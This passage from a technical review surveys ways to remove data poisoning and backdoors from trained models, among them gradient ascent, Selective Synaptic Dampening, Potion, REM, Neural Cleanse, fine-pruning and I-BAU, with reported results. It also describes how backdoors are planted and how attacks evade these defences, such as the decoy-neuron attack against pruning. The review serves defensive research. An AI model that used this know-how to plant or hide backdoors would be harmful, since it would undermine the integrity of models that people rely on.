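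Some of the difficulty may be unrelated to poison. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) finds that even after models unlearn entirely clean data, slightly altered inputs can still distinguish them from retrained models.

### How gradient ascent goes wrong

When clean gradients cannot undo the damage, the obvious alternative is gradient ascent on the poisoned examples, but this often ruins the model. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. The forget set and the retain set usually have a lot in common, so raising the model's loss on the forget set also raises its loss on the retain set.

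They tried gradient ascent, with and without gradient descent on the retain set, on a smaller image classifier, ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either changed the model very little or broke it. A few worked on one of the forget sets, but they used about a quarter as much computation as retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

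When the forget set was just ten random images, some runs of gradient ascent passed close to the retrained models. But the researchers could identify the right step size and stopping point only by comparing against those retrained models, and an owner who already had a retrained model would not need to unlearn anything.

If the forget set is chosen at random, a retrained model should classify the deleted images about as well as new test images. With 500 random images, the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its true accuracy by 10 percentage points or more is below 0.0001. Gradient ascent has the wrong aim in this case, because lowering accuracy on the deleted images moves the model away from the retrained one.

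Poisoned examples are not a random sample of the training data, and whether this argument applies to them depends on their labels. A model retrained without the poison would not classify a frog image containing the trigger as an aeroplane, so using gradient ascent to raise the loss on that false label is right, at least at first. Witches' Brew alters images but leaves their labels correct. A retrained model would still classify an altered picture of a dog as a dog, so gradient ascent on that picture trains the model against the correct label.

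Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also show how overlap between the two sets causes harm in a very simple model. Suppose all the training examples lie in the same direction, so that the model has one weight w and every example has the loss e^(−w). A penalty of (λ/2)w² keeps the weight from growing without limit. Retraining after deleting some examples changes nothing, because the average loss on the rest is still e^(−w). Combining descent and ascent with equal weight gives

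e^(−w) − e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²

The two losses cancel, leaving only the penalty, which is smallest at w = 0. With λ = 0.01, for example, the original and retrained models both have w ≈ 3.39, but the unlearning method erases everything the model had learned. Stopping early only limits the damage, because the first step already moves w away from this value. The same can happen when the two sets only partly overlap.

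Training on the retain set afterwards may not undo the harm. In another example, 14 labelled points sit at four positions on a line, and the owner deletes two of the four positive points at the last position. A retrained model classifies 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly. With ascent, the two deleted points cancel the two that remain beside them, so the model behaves as if that position were empty and misclassifies both. Its new boundary is a local minimum, which small steps cannot improve, so further training can leave the model stuck there.

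Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that these models are far simpler than a deep network. The models also weight ascent and descent equally, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues set β to 0.999 in NegGrad+, which gave the forget set a weight of only 0.001. A smaller weight on ascent can avoid the cancellation in a particular example, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that a similar counterexample exists for any choice of weights.

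Even when ascent breaks the link between a trigger and the attacker's label, it may create a new one. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, trace this to the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Write p_k for the probability that the model gives class k, and z_k for the raw score from which it calculates that probability. For a triggered image labelled "aeroplane", the gradient is

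- p_aeroplane − 1 for the score of "aeroplane", which is negative;
- p_k for the score of every other class k, which is positive.

Following these signs, an ascent step lowers the score for "aeroplane" and raises all the others, with the largest increase going to the next most likely class. The update does not specifically favour the correct class, "frog". If "truck" is the next most likely, the model may start classifying triggered frogs as trucks, an error that the attack success rate does not count.

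### Whether newer methods change the result

Later work has improved on some of these results but has not overturned the overall finding. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers apply the term "machine unlearning" too loosely to language models, still cites unlearning's failure against poisoned data as current.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) provides the clearest evidence in favour of gradient ascent, which it tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Ascent on genuine triggered examples removed even a backdoor designed to resist repair, but it was unstable and often destroyed clean accuracy after the backdoor was gone. The paper's own method, TBAR, restricts the direction in which the weights can move and was much less sensitive to when training stopped.

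Thota and Nilizadeh kept ascent under control in their summarisation models by taking at most 50 steps, each a tenth of the size used in fine-tuning. They ran their quality check on 500 clean documents every ten steps and went back to the previous version if the model failed. The check protects the model's ordinary performance but does not show whether the poison is gone.

Chapagain and colleagues insert the trigger into copies of clean texts and train the model to give both versions of each text the same answer, without using ascent. This training does not encourage the model to move the trigger's effect to another class. In their tests on text classifiers, it restored more correct answers on triggered inputs than existing methods did. The owner has to know or reconstruct the trigger, so the method can't be used against poison that has no trigger, such as Witches' Brew.

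Repairing only the end of a network is unreliable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested an edit that removes the directions in which a layer's activations best separate poisoned images from clean ones. When they applied it to the last layer of VGG-16, an older image classifier, a patch trigger still worked 63% of the time, even though they had identified every poisoned image. The edit was effective against the trigger only when they applied it to a layer in the middle of the network.

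None of these results covers all the attacks that Pawelczyk and colleagues used, and some newer methods exceed that study's computation budget. On poisoned CIFAR-10 data, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that its own method, RELOAD, uses 44% as much computation as retraining and that SCRUB uses 27%.

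## Removing poison when only some of it has been found

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave every repair method the complete list of poisoned examples. In corrective unlearning, the owner has only part of that list and does not know how much is missing. Goel and colleagues judge such a repair by two measures:

- Corrected accuracy is the share of affected inputs to which the repaired model gives the true label. In the CIFAR-10 case, the affected inputs are all pictures with white pixels in the corner, including new ones.
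- Retain accuracy is the model's accuracy on all other inputs.

Goel and colleagues warn that when the identified set of poison is small and the manipulation is hard to see, it may be impossible to train a detector on that set to catch the rest. Each CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and a detector can learn little from 50 examples about which of those numbers matter.

Their benchmark therefore measures how quickly corrected accuracy rises with the discovery rate. They trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and raised the discovery rate from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 points. One version of the dataset contained the 500 images with white pixels. In another, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, which made 5,000 labels wrong.

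When the poison was swapped labels, retraining without the identified images helped more as more of them were found. When the poison was a backdoor trigger, retraining failed if less than 80% of the poisoned images had been found, so about 100 remaining images, 0.2% of the training data, were enough to preserve the backdoor. Methods that continue training on the retain set, such as SCRUB, also did poorly because that set still contained the undiscovered poisoned images.

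Selective Synaptic Dampening was the exception, restoring the correct labels on triggered images when the owner had found only 50 of the 500 poisoned images. It took under two minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining. But it lowered retain accuracy by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 90.5%, and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. It did not help with the swapped labels.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

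*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) presents a method designed for privacy requests. It assumes that some weights matter a great deal to the forget set and very little to everything else, and it shrinks those weights without further training.

1. Measure how important each weight is to the whole training set D. The importance of weight θᵢ is the average of its squared loss gradient:

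   Fᵢ(D) = average over D of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

A large value means that a small change to the weight would change the loss noticeably. These averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a standard approximation to the curvature of the loss.
2. Calculate the same average over the forget set S, which gives Fᵢ(S).
3. Select the weight if Fᵢ(S) > αFᵢ(D). The threshold α sets how specialised to S a weight must be to be selected.
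4. Multiply each selected weight by λFᵢ(D)/Fᵢ(S) or 1, whichever is smaller. The constant λ controls how much the weights shrink.

Suppose α is 10 and λ is 1. A weight with an importance of 0.5 on the forget set and 0.01 on the whole training set has a ratio of 50, so the method divides it by 50. A weight with importances of 0.02 and 0.01 has a ratio of 2, so the method leaves it unchanged.

Foster and colleagues developed this method from a cruder rule that zeroes every weight with any importance to the forget set. That rule would ruin the model, since most weights matter at least slightly to both sets. Comparing each weight's importance to the two sets protects the shared weights, and shrinking weights in proportion avoids treating one just over the threshold like one far above it.

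The method was not designed for incomplete forget sets, but two of its features help with them. It never trains on the retain set, so the model cannot relearn the backdoor from the hidden poison. The hidden poison also has little effect on the ratios. If the owner has found 50 of 500 poisoned images, the other 450 make up less than 1% of the remaining data and barely raise the average in step 1. The 50 images also identify much the same weights as all 500 would, because they share a trigger and a label.

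Shrinking the outlying weights removes the backdoor, but the swapped labels produce no comparable outliers. Goel and colleagues found that with the trigger, a few weights had importance ratios far above the rest, as high as 800, while with the swapped labels no ratio reached 200. This fits their explanation that a backdoor depends on a small group of weights that link the white pixels to "aeroplane", while confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many weights that the model also needs for other purposes.

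Goel and colleagues also found that their results were highly sensitive to the choice of α and the shrinking constant. For each result, they tried 50 combinations and picked the one with the highest average of validation accuracy and the share of identified poison whose predicted label had changed.

### Potion: better estimates and a stopping rule

Schoepf and Foster attribute the lost accuracy to errors in the importance estimates and to this way of tuning. The ratio in step 3 is very sensitive to such errors when its denominator is close to zero. If the method estimates a weight's importance to the training set at a tenth of its true value, the ratio is ten times too high, and the method may shrink a weight that matters for ordinary images.

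Their estimate builds on a variant that Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) describe in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*. The variant needs no labels, because it replaces the loss with the squared length of the model's output vector f(x). Potion uses the length itself:

Ωᵢ = average over x of |∂‖f(x)‖/∂θᵢ|

By the chain rule, squaring the output norm ‖f(x)‖ multiplies each image's gradient by 2‖f(x)‖, so images with large outputs dominate the average. In simulations with random outputs, leaving out the square produced fewer extreme values.

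Potion also replaces the tuning with a search. It starts with a threshold that selects only the weights with the highest ratios, then lowers the threshold in small steps. After each step, it checks how often the model still gives the identified poison the attacker's label. It stops when this rate falls to 20% of its starting level.

The target is above zero because some of the poisoned images are aeroplanes. If the attacker picked images at random from ten classes, about a tenth of them were already labelled "aeroplane", and a repaired model should still classify them that way. Goel and colleagues' tuning rewarded every changed label, so it could favour settings that damaged the model badly enough to misclassify real aeroplanes. Schoepf and Foster suspect that this caused some of the largest drops in accuracy. The owner cannot detect such damage by checking accuracy on the retain set, because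 that accuracy also falls when a repair works and the model stops predicting the false labels on the undetected poison.

They repeated the trigger experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images. The results below are averaged over all discovery rates from 10% to 100%. "Healed" means the share of triggered test images that the model labels correctly, relative to a model retrained without any poison.

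| Repair | Poison healed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 0 |
| Retraining without the identified poison | 40.7% | +0.04 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.4% | −5.68 |
| The same, with Potion's stopping rule | 87.5% | −3.76 |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.41 |

On CIFAR-10, Potion took about 11 seconds and retraining took 141. When only one poisoned image had been identified, Potion still removed 68% of the poison on average, although the result varied widely between runs. Retraining and the original dampening method removed almost none in that test.

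Schoepf and Foster used the same settings on a vision transformer, a larger and more modern image model, trained on the Imagenette photographs. Potion healed 97% of the poison when the trigger was a patch in a fixed corner and 98% when the corner varied from image to image. It healed only 81% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture, possibly because this is harder to separate from the image's real content. On the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 classes, it healed 71% of the corner-patch poison.

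They left out label errors that have no trigger. In their view, these errors share no feature that a method could remove, so the owner has to find every one.

### Discovery rate and regularity

Schoepf and colleagues disagree that such cases are out of reach. They arrange corrective unlearning tasks along two axes, the discovery rate and the regularity of the corruption, and test three levels of regularity. Random wrong labels have low regularity, swaps between two classes have medium regularity, and a shared trigger has high regularity. Earlier methods each work in one part of this space and fail elsewhere:

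| Method | Random wrong labels | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, SCRUB | Wrong labels that nobody has found stay in the model, but do little harm beyond those images | Fail until the owner has found most of the poison |
| Potion | Damages the model badly, even when the owner has found every error | Works at low discovery rates |
| Example-tied dropout | Works even if the owner has found nothing | Fails |

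Potion fails on random errors because it looks for a small group of responsible weights. The model has to memorise 1,000 unrelated errors separately, and they are unlikely to be stored in the same few weights. Lowering the threshold until the model forgets them shrinks many weights that it needs. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent does worse on random errors for the same reason.

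Example-tied dropout, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced in 2023, has to be in place before training begins. It divides the neurons in each layer into two groups. Every training example uses all the "generalisation" neurons but only a small, fixed, random subset of the "memorisation" neurons. After training, the owner switches off all the memorisation neurons.

In the earlier case of a cat photograph labelled "chair", the network can fit the false label most easily through the neurons reserved for that photograph, and the error disappears when the owner turns them off. But the white pixels appear in 500 images with the same label, so the network learns them in the generalisation neurons, like any other useful feature, and the backdoor survives.

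### How REM works

REM applies the idea of a disposable set of neurons to a model that has finished ordinary training. REM needs the training data and the identified part of the poison.

**Expand.** REM adds new neurons with random weights to each layer. In an image network such as ResNet-9, these are extra channels in the convolutional layers.

**Remove.** It then unlearns the identified poison from the original neurons using negative preference optimisation. It does not use the retain set, because that would bring the backdoor back. Zhang, Lin and colleagues developed negative preference optimisation for language models in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). It adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but uses only the rejected answers.

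Let r be the model's current probability of giving the unwanted answer, divided by the probability before unlearning. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Its gradient equals the one used in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so this factor is 1 and the first step is identical to gradient ascent. With β = 1, the factor has fallen to about 0.18 by the time the unwanted answer is a tenth as likely as before, and it approaches zero as r does. Ordinary gradient ascent has no such slowdown.

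REM stops this step once the model assigns the attacker's label to fewer than 20% of the identified poisoned examples. The model has usually lost some accuracy on ordinary inputs by then.

**Repair and redirect.** REM now trains the enlarged network on the entire training set, including the identified poison with its false labels. Each image passes through all the original neurons and a random 20% of the new ones, except that the identified poisoned images all share the same 20%. Because REM has just removed the backdoor from the original neurons and keeps applying negative preference optimisation to them, the network can most easily relearn the backdoor in the new neurons that these images share.

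The hidden poison has random paths, which on average include a fifth of the neurons in the shared path. The intention is that hidden poisoned images will also rely on the backdoor there instead of restoring it in the original neurons. Clean images continue to use the original neurons, which already contain most of what the model knows about them, and training on these images restores the lost accuracy. (The published formula puts the cross-entropy loss in place of the probability in r. Taken literally, this would push both parts of the training in the wrong direction, so the description here follows the original definition.)

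**Drop.** REM removes or switches off the new neurons, and the backdoor should go with them.

Schoepf and colleagues tracked the process in a ResNet-9 poisoned with a trigger, with half of the poisoned images discovered. Before the repair, the original neurons alone assigned the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned images. After five epochs, they did so for about 10%, but the network still assigned the attacker's label when the shared path was switched on.

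### Results across both axes

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images, three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates. The score is the share of corrupted training images that the model now labels correctly, multiplied by its accuracy on a clean test set. A method therefore can't score well if it removes the poison but ruins the model, or if it leaves both unchanged.

| Repair of ResNet-9 | Corrupted images healed | Clean test accuracy | Combined score |
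|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.72 |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.16 |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.52 |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 57.0% | 88.0% | 50.11 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.50 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.40 |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.40 |

REM used about 11% of the original training time, slightly more than Potion's 9%. It also scored highest with a vision transformer on photographs of house numbers, at 73.27 compared with 67.14 for gradient ascent and 56.36 for retraining. Potion ran out of memory in that test.

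Potion's score of 36.16 is not a reason for an owner with a backdoored model to prefer retraining, because the score weights all three kinds of corruption equally and Potion targets only triggers. Its average accuracies in the table multiply to 26, well below its average score, so it did well on both measures in some runs and badly on both in others. Its results also depend on the set-up. In another set of runs with smaller reserved paths, Potion scored 67.68, not far behind REM's 76.38, but the models in those runs were already better before any repair.

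REM's lead depends partly on network size. The table shows results for a ResNet-9 with half its usual capacity, which leaves less room to memorise random errors. At full capacity, REM scored 59.65 and retraining 40.41.

Redirection seems to play a smaller role in Schoepf and colleagues' tests than their description of it as essential implies. Fine-tuning on the retain set without redirection, while still applying negative preference optimisation to the original neurons, scored 69.82, so redirection added fewer than four points. Most of the improvement over negative preference optimisation alone came from restoring accuracy while continuing to suppress the identified poison. A version that assigned paths with full knowledge of the hidden poison did slightly better than REM, so REM's path assignment could be improved somewhat.

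### Conditions the benchmarks take for granted

In all these experiments, the identified poison was a random sample of all the poison. This is realistic if the owner checks a random part of the dataset by hand. An automatic search will instead find the kinds of poison it is good at detecting. If an attacker plants two triggers and the search exposes only one, the forget set contains no information about the other that Potion or REM could use to remove it.

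The forget sets also contained no clean images, but detectors are far less precise. About 82% of the images that Delta-Influence flagged in the CIFAR-10 patch attack were clean, and a perfectly repaired model would still agree with their labels. Potion and REM would both continue unlearning until the model agreed with only about 20% of the flagged images' labels, which they could achieve only by making it misclassify clean images. An owner would have to check the flagged images first or raise the stopping point to allow for the clean ones.

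These stopping rules do not suit clean-label poison such as Witches' Brew, because a repaired model should still agree with the poisoned images' labels. The rules also need adjusting when there are few classes. In a two-class problem, half of the poisoned images may originally have had the attacker's label, so the 20% target is too low.

None of the attackers in these benchmarks adapted to the defence. Goel and colleagues say that corrective methods should withstand attackers who know how they work, but leave testing this to later research. An attacker who knew about Selective Synaptic Dampening might try to spread the backdoor over more weights so that no small group stands out. Potion's weaker results against the wave pattern, which was not designed to defeat it, suggest that such an attack is worth trying.

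Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. Potion's ImageNet test is the main exception, and its results were clearly weaker than those on CIFAR-10.

### Later methods and larger models

RELOAD, the method from *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, works without the forget set itself. If the owner saved the total gradient over all the training data at the end of training, subtracting the retain set's gradient leaves the forget set's:

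∇L(forget) = ∇L(all) − ∇L(retain)

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in that direction, resets some of the weights to random values and fine-tunes on the retain set. It resets weights whose gradient on the forget set is small compared with the total gradient, on the reasoning that a small gradient means the weight already fits those examples well. Selective Synaptic Dampening does nearly the opposite, targeting weights with large gradients on the forget set.

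With 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, RELOAD reached high corrected accuracy when only 10% of them had been found, even though its last step trains on a retain set that still contains the other 90. On CIFAR-100, an older and slower method did better against poisoning.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, consider an owner who no longer has any of the training data but knows what the corruption looks like. The owner adds the same trigger and false label to about 1,000 other images and briefly fine-tunes the model on them, which makes the backdoor stronger. The change in the weights gives an estimate of the backdoor's direction. Their method, CUTS, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

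θ_repaired = θ − α(θ_fine-tuned − θ)

It chooses the smallest α that brings the attack success rate on those images down to 1%. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* estimates the direction in a similar way when the owner has a small set of examples with the true trigger.

Mozafari and colleagues tested CUTS on the image encoder of CLIP, with 2%, 10% or 20% of the training images poisoned. They scored each method by multiplying its clean accuracy by the share of triggered images on which the attack fails. CUTS averaged 90.3, close to the 94.5 of a model trained without the poison, while Potion averaged 54.5. On CIFAR-10, Potion's clean accuracy fell to about 10% once a tenth of the training set was poisoned. Potion was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had only the 1,000 new images, whereas it normally also measures each weight's importance on the original training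 data.

CUTS can also reduce the effect of random label errors by fine-tuning on images with random labels. It recovered 69% of the accuracy that CLIP had lost to label errors, but only 35% in networks without pretraining. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which seems to make the directions for clean and corrupted learning easier to separate.

There is little direct evidence for language models. Schoepf and colleagues tested REM only on images, but they expect it to carry over because its extra neurons can be placed around the feed-forward layers that all transformers have. RELOAD has been tested on language models, but the task was to remove facts about invented authors, not poison. It worked for 1% of the authors, but at 5% and 10% the model lost too much of its general ability.

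The closest case is Thota and Nilizadeh's work on summarisation models, where retraining succeeded even though the search had missed some of the poison. The outcome differed from that of the CIFAR-10 backdoor, probably because the poison in this study had no trigger. Thousands of clean examples taught the model to summarise the same kind of document faithfully, which probably outweighed the remaining poison. Clean examples do not counteract a backdoor in this way, because they never contain the trigger.

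## Repairing an image classifier without access to the poisoned data

Someone who downloads a poisoned CIFAR-10 classifier has its weights and perhaps a few hundred clean images, but none of the 500 altered images used to poison it. Selective Synaptic Dampening and Potion do not work in this case, because both need examples already identified as poisoned. The user can fine-tune the classifier on the clean images, but none of them contain the trigger, so the classifier may still respond to it.

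How well fine-tuning works depends on how far it moves the weights. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned four backdoored classifiers on clean images for one pass through the data, and the attack still succeeded more than 93% of the time on all four. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) fine-tuned with a high learning rate, which cut the success rate of a similar attack from almost 100% to 3% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 87.2%. To repair a network more selectively, a defender must first work out what the trigger looks like or where in the network the backdoor is.

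### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign every picture to a given class. It repeats this for each class and checks whether one of the changes is suspiciously small. In the running example, adding three white pixels makes the classifier label any picture "aeroplane", while making it label every picture "truck" would normally take a much larger change.

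1. Pick a class y_t. Define a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel. Applying them to an image x gives

   x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

   A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel completely and a value of 0 leaves it alone.
2. Search for the mask and pattern that minimise, over the clean images,

   L(f(x′), y_t) + λ|m|

   where f is the model, L is the classification loss and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The first term makes the trigger work and the second keeps it small. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.
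3. Repeat the search for every class.
4. Compare the mask sizes. Take their median, then calculate how far each size is from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of a class is its own distance divided by 1.4826 × MAD. A class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2 is a suspected target.
5. Add the reconstructed trigger to some of the clean images, keep their correct labels, and train the model on them.

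Suppose the search on the CIFAR-10 model gives a mask size of 3 for "aeroplane" and sizes of 50, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 68 and 70 for the other classes. The median is 59 and the MAD is 6.5, so the index for "aeroplane" is 56/9.64, or about 5.8. No other class exceeds 1.2. In the last step, the model learns to classify a frog with white corner pixels as a frog, which it could not learn from the clean pictures alone.

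Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, four of which had a white square covering about 1% of the image as their trigger. All six scored above 3 on the anomaly index, while clean versions of the same models scored below 2. For most repairs, they trained the model for one epoch on a tenth of the training data, with the reconstructed trigger added to a fifth of those images. In a traffic-sign classifier, the attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.1% and clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. The highest attack success rate after repair in any of the six models was 6.7%.

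A reconstructed trigger can help repair a model even if it doesn't match the real one. One face-recognition model had a trigger covering 3,481 pixels, and the search found a working mask with a total size of 311 in another part of the image. Training on this substitute cut the real trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 3.7%. Wang and colleagues also tried removing the neurons that responded most to the substitute, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time because it activated partly different neurons.

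The search takes longer when there are more classes. For a face recogniser with 1,283 people, it took 14.6 seconds per person, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. Stopping most searches early reduced that to 1.3 hours.

### Triggers that escape the search

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern of pixels and that the attacker targets only a few classes. Wang and colleagues tested it with larger triggers and more target classes. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the outlier test failed once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14, about 19% of the picture. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets, because the small masks no longer stood out. Reconstruction still worked with many targets. When all 43 classes were targeted, training on the reconstructed triggers for every class reduced the attack's average success rate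 to 2.8%, so an owner who distrusts the outlier test can skip it and patch every class.

Other triggers make the reconstruction itself fail. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that reconstruction cannot represent a trigger such as a change in artistic style, which alters each image differently. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a backdoored CIFAR-10 model reached a maximum index of 0.81, lower than the clean model's 1.32.

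A small change to an image can also make a classifier predict a class that nobody has poisoned. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found working triggers for clean classes, and on CIFAR-10 the reconstructed trigger for "aeroplane" resembled an actual aeroplane. Such a pattern reflects what the model has learned about aeroplanes and is not evidence of an attack.

### Pruning neurons that stay inactive on clean images

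Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, assume that a backdoor uses spare neurons, which are inactive on clean images and respond only to the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the model, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The defender stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen by a set amount, four percentage points in their tests, and then fine-tunes the remaining network on the clean images.

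Pruning alone cut the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%. Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to evade it, assuming an attacker who controls the whole training process:

1. Train a clean model and remove its inactive neurons.
2. Train the smaller network on the poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with the normal task.
3. Put the removed neurons back as decoys, with their biases lowered so that they stay inactive.

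A defender who prunes this model removes the decoys first. In the face recogniser, the attack kept working until clean accuracy fell below 23%.

The fine-tuning step deals with this attack. Gradient descent changes only the weights of neurons that are active on some training input, so it changes the shared neurons of the pruning-aware attack but not the silent neurons of an ordinary backdoor. In a speech recogniser, fine-tuning alone reduced the ordinary attack's success rate from 77% to 43.5%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced it to 2%. The combination reduced the pruning-aware attack's success rate from 78% to 0%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points in both cases, and fine-tuning took a few minutes on fast graphics processors.

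It was less effective on a traffic-sign detector, where it cut the ordinary attack's success rate from 99.1% to 28.8%. The attacker only wanted the sign misread, so any wrong answer counted as a success.

Later results for fine-pruning vary widely, even on simple, fixed triggers. Wu and Wang found that fine-pruning with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images lowered a checkerboard trigger's success rate from almost 100% to 5.3%. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), Zeng, Chen and colleagues used 5,000 clean images, a white-square trigger and a different network, and fine-pruning lowered the rate only from 98.3% to 96.7%. A defender who cannot test for the trigger cannot know which outcome to expect.

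### Pruning neurons that bring out the backdoor

Wu and Wang's method, adversarial neuron pruning, tests neurons for sensitivity rather than activity. It multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ lie between −ε and ε, and searches for the changes across all neurons that most increase the loss on clean images.

When Wu and Wang perturbed the weights and biases of neurons in backdoored models, most of the misclassified pictures were assigned to the attacker's chosen class, even though none contained the trigger. In a clean model, the errors did not favour that class. Their explanation is that a backdoor neuron barely activates on clean pictures, but slightly larger weights or a larger bias can make it activate. The defender can therefore activate the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

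To decide which neurons to remove, the method gives each one a mask value m between 0 and 1 and minimises

α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's value. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second term lowers the mask values of neurons that cause errors when the search perturbs them. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, then removed every neuron whose mask value ended below 0.2, without any fine-tuning.

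The method needs few images because it evaluates ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons rather than its 11 million weights. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, it cut the success rate of an attack with a checkerboard trigger from almost 100% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 90.2%. Across six attacks, including two clean-label attacks and triggers that differ from image to image, clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average and no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. The repair took about four minutes, compared with 24 for fine-pruning in the same tests.

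The method assumes that backdoor neurons are more sensitive than useful ones, and how well the search separates them depends on its settings. Against a trigger blended over the whole picture, one search step with ε = 0.4 left an attack success rate of 0.5%, but ten steps left 31% because too many ordinary neurons also appeared sensitive. With ε = 0.1, one step left 65% and ten steps left 0.9%. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a known attack and reusing them, which works only if the unknown backdoor behaves similarly.

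### Training against every small trigger at once

Zeng and colleagues avoid having to identify either the target class or the responsible neurons. Their method, I-BAU, trains the model to withstand the most harmful pattern δ that anyone could add to all the clean images:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner search finds one pattern that makes the model, with weights θ, as wrong as possible on the n clean images. The outer step changes the weights so that the model gives the correct labels despite the pattern. C limits the size of the pattern.

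This can erase an unknown trigger because the trigger is one of the patterns the search covers. If the attacker's trigger amounts to adding the same pattern to every image, and its size is at most C, the average loss it causes cannot exceed the maximum over those patterns. With cross-entropy, every misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If training brings the maximum average loss down to 0.07, no allowed pattern, including the real trigger, can fool the model on more than about a tenth of the clean images. The argument covers only those images, but Zeng and colleagues also prove bounds on how far the protection extends to new ones.

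The obvious way to train is to alternate between finding the worst pattern and updating the model on images that contain it. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times, and the attack success rate fell erratically and differed widely between runs. Part of the trouble is that every change to the weights also changes which pattern is worst. If δ(θ) is the pattern found for weights θ and H is the average loss, the full gradient is

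∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ

The simple method uses only the first term. At an exact peak inside the size limit, ∂H/∂δ is zero, so the second term is also zero and omitting it makes no difference, but a real search stops short of the peak. I-BAU estimates the second term from second derivatives. This estimate is approximate because it is strictly valid only at a peak, but it made the attack's success rate fall faster and more smoothly than the simple method did.

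On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 clean images, I-BAU cut the success rate of a white-square attack from 98.3% to 12.3%, close to the 10% that Zeng and colleagues count as chance. Clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.4%. In another attack, the trigger shifts every class to the next one. I-BAU reduced that attack's success rate from 85.0% to 10.5%, but clean accuracy fell six points. Neural Cleanse left the success rate at 82.9% because every class was a target.

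With only 100 clean images, I-BAU reduced another trigger's success rate from almost 100% to 4%, though clean accuracy dropped from 84.9% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse had no effect in that test. In most of these experiments, 20% of the training data was poisoned, far more than in the running case. But I-BAU also worked when only 0.5% was poisoned, leaving an attack success rate of 13.1%.

I-BAU took about 7 seconds on average to bring the attack success rate below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse and 45 for fine-pruning. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate and would have to decide when to stop from clean accuracy alone.

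### Allowing a different trigger for each image

A search for one shared pattern may miss a trigger that changes from image to image. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets the perturbation differ for each image. But small perturbations tailored to a single image can fool almost any classifier, and most of them have nothing to do with the backdoor. Training against all of them lowers accuracy on clean images.

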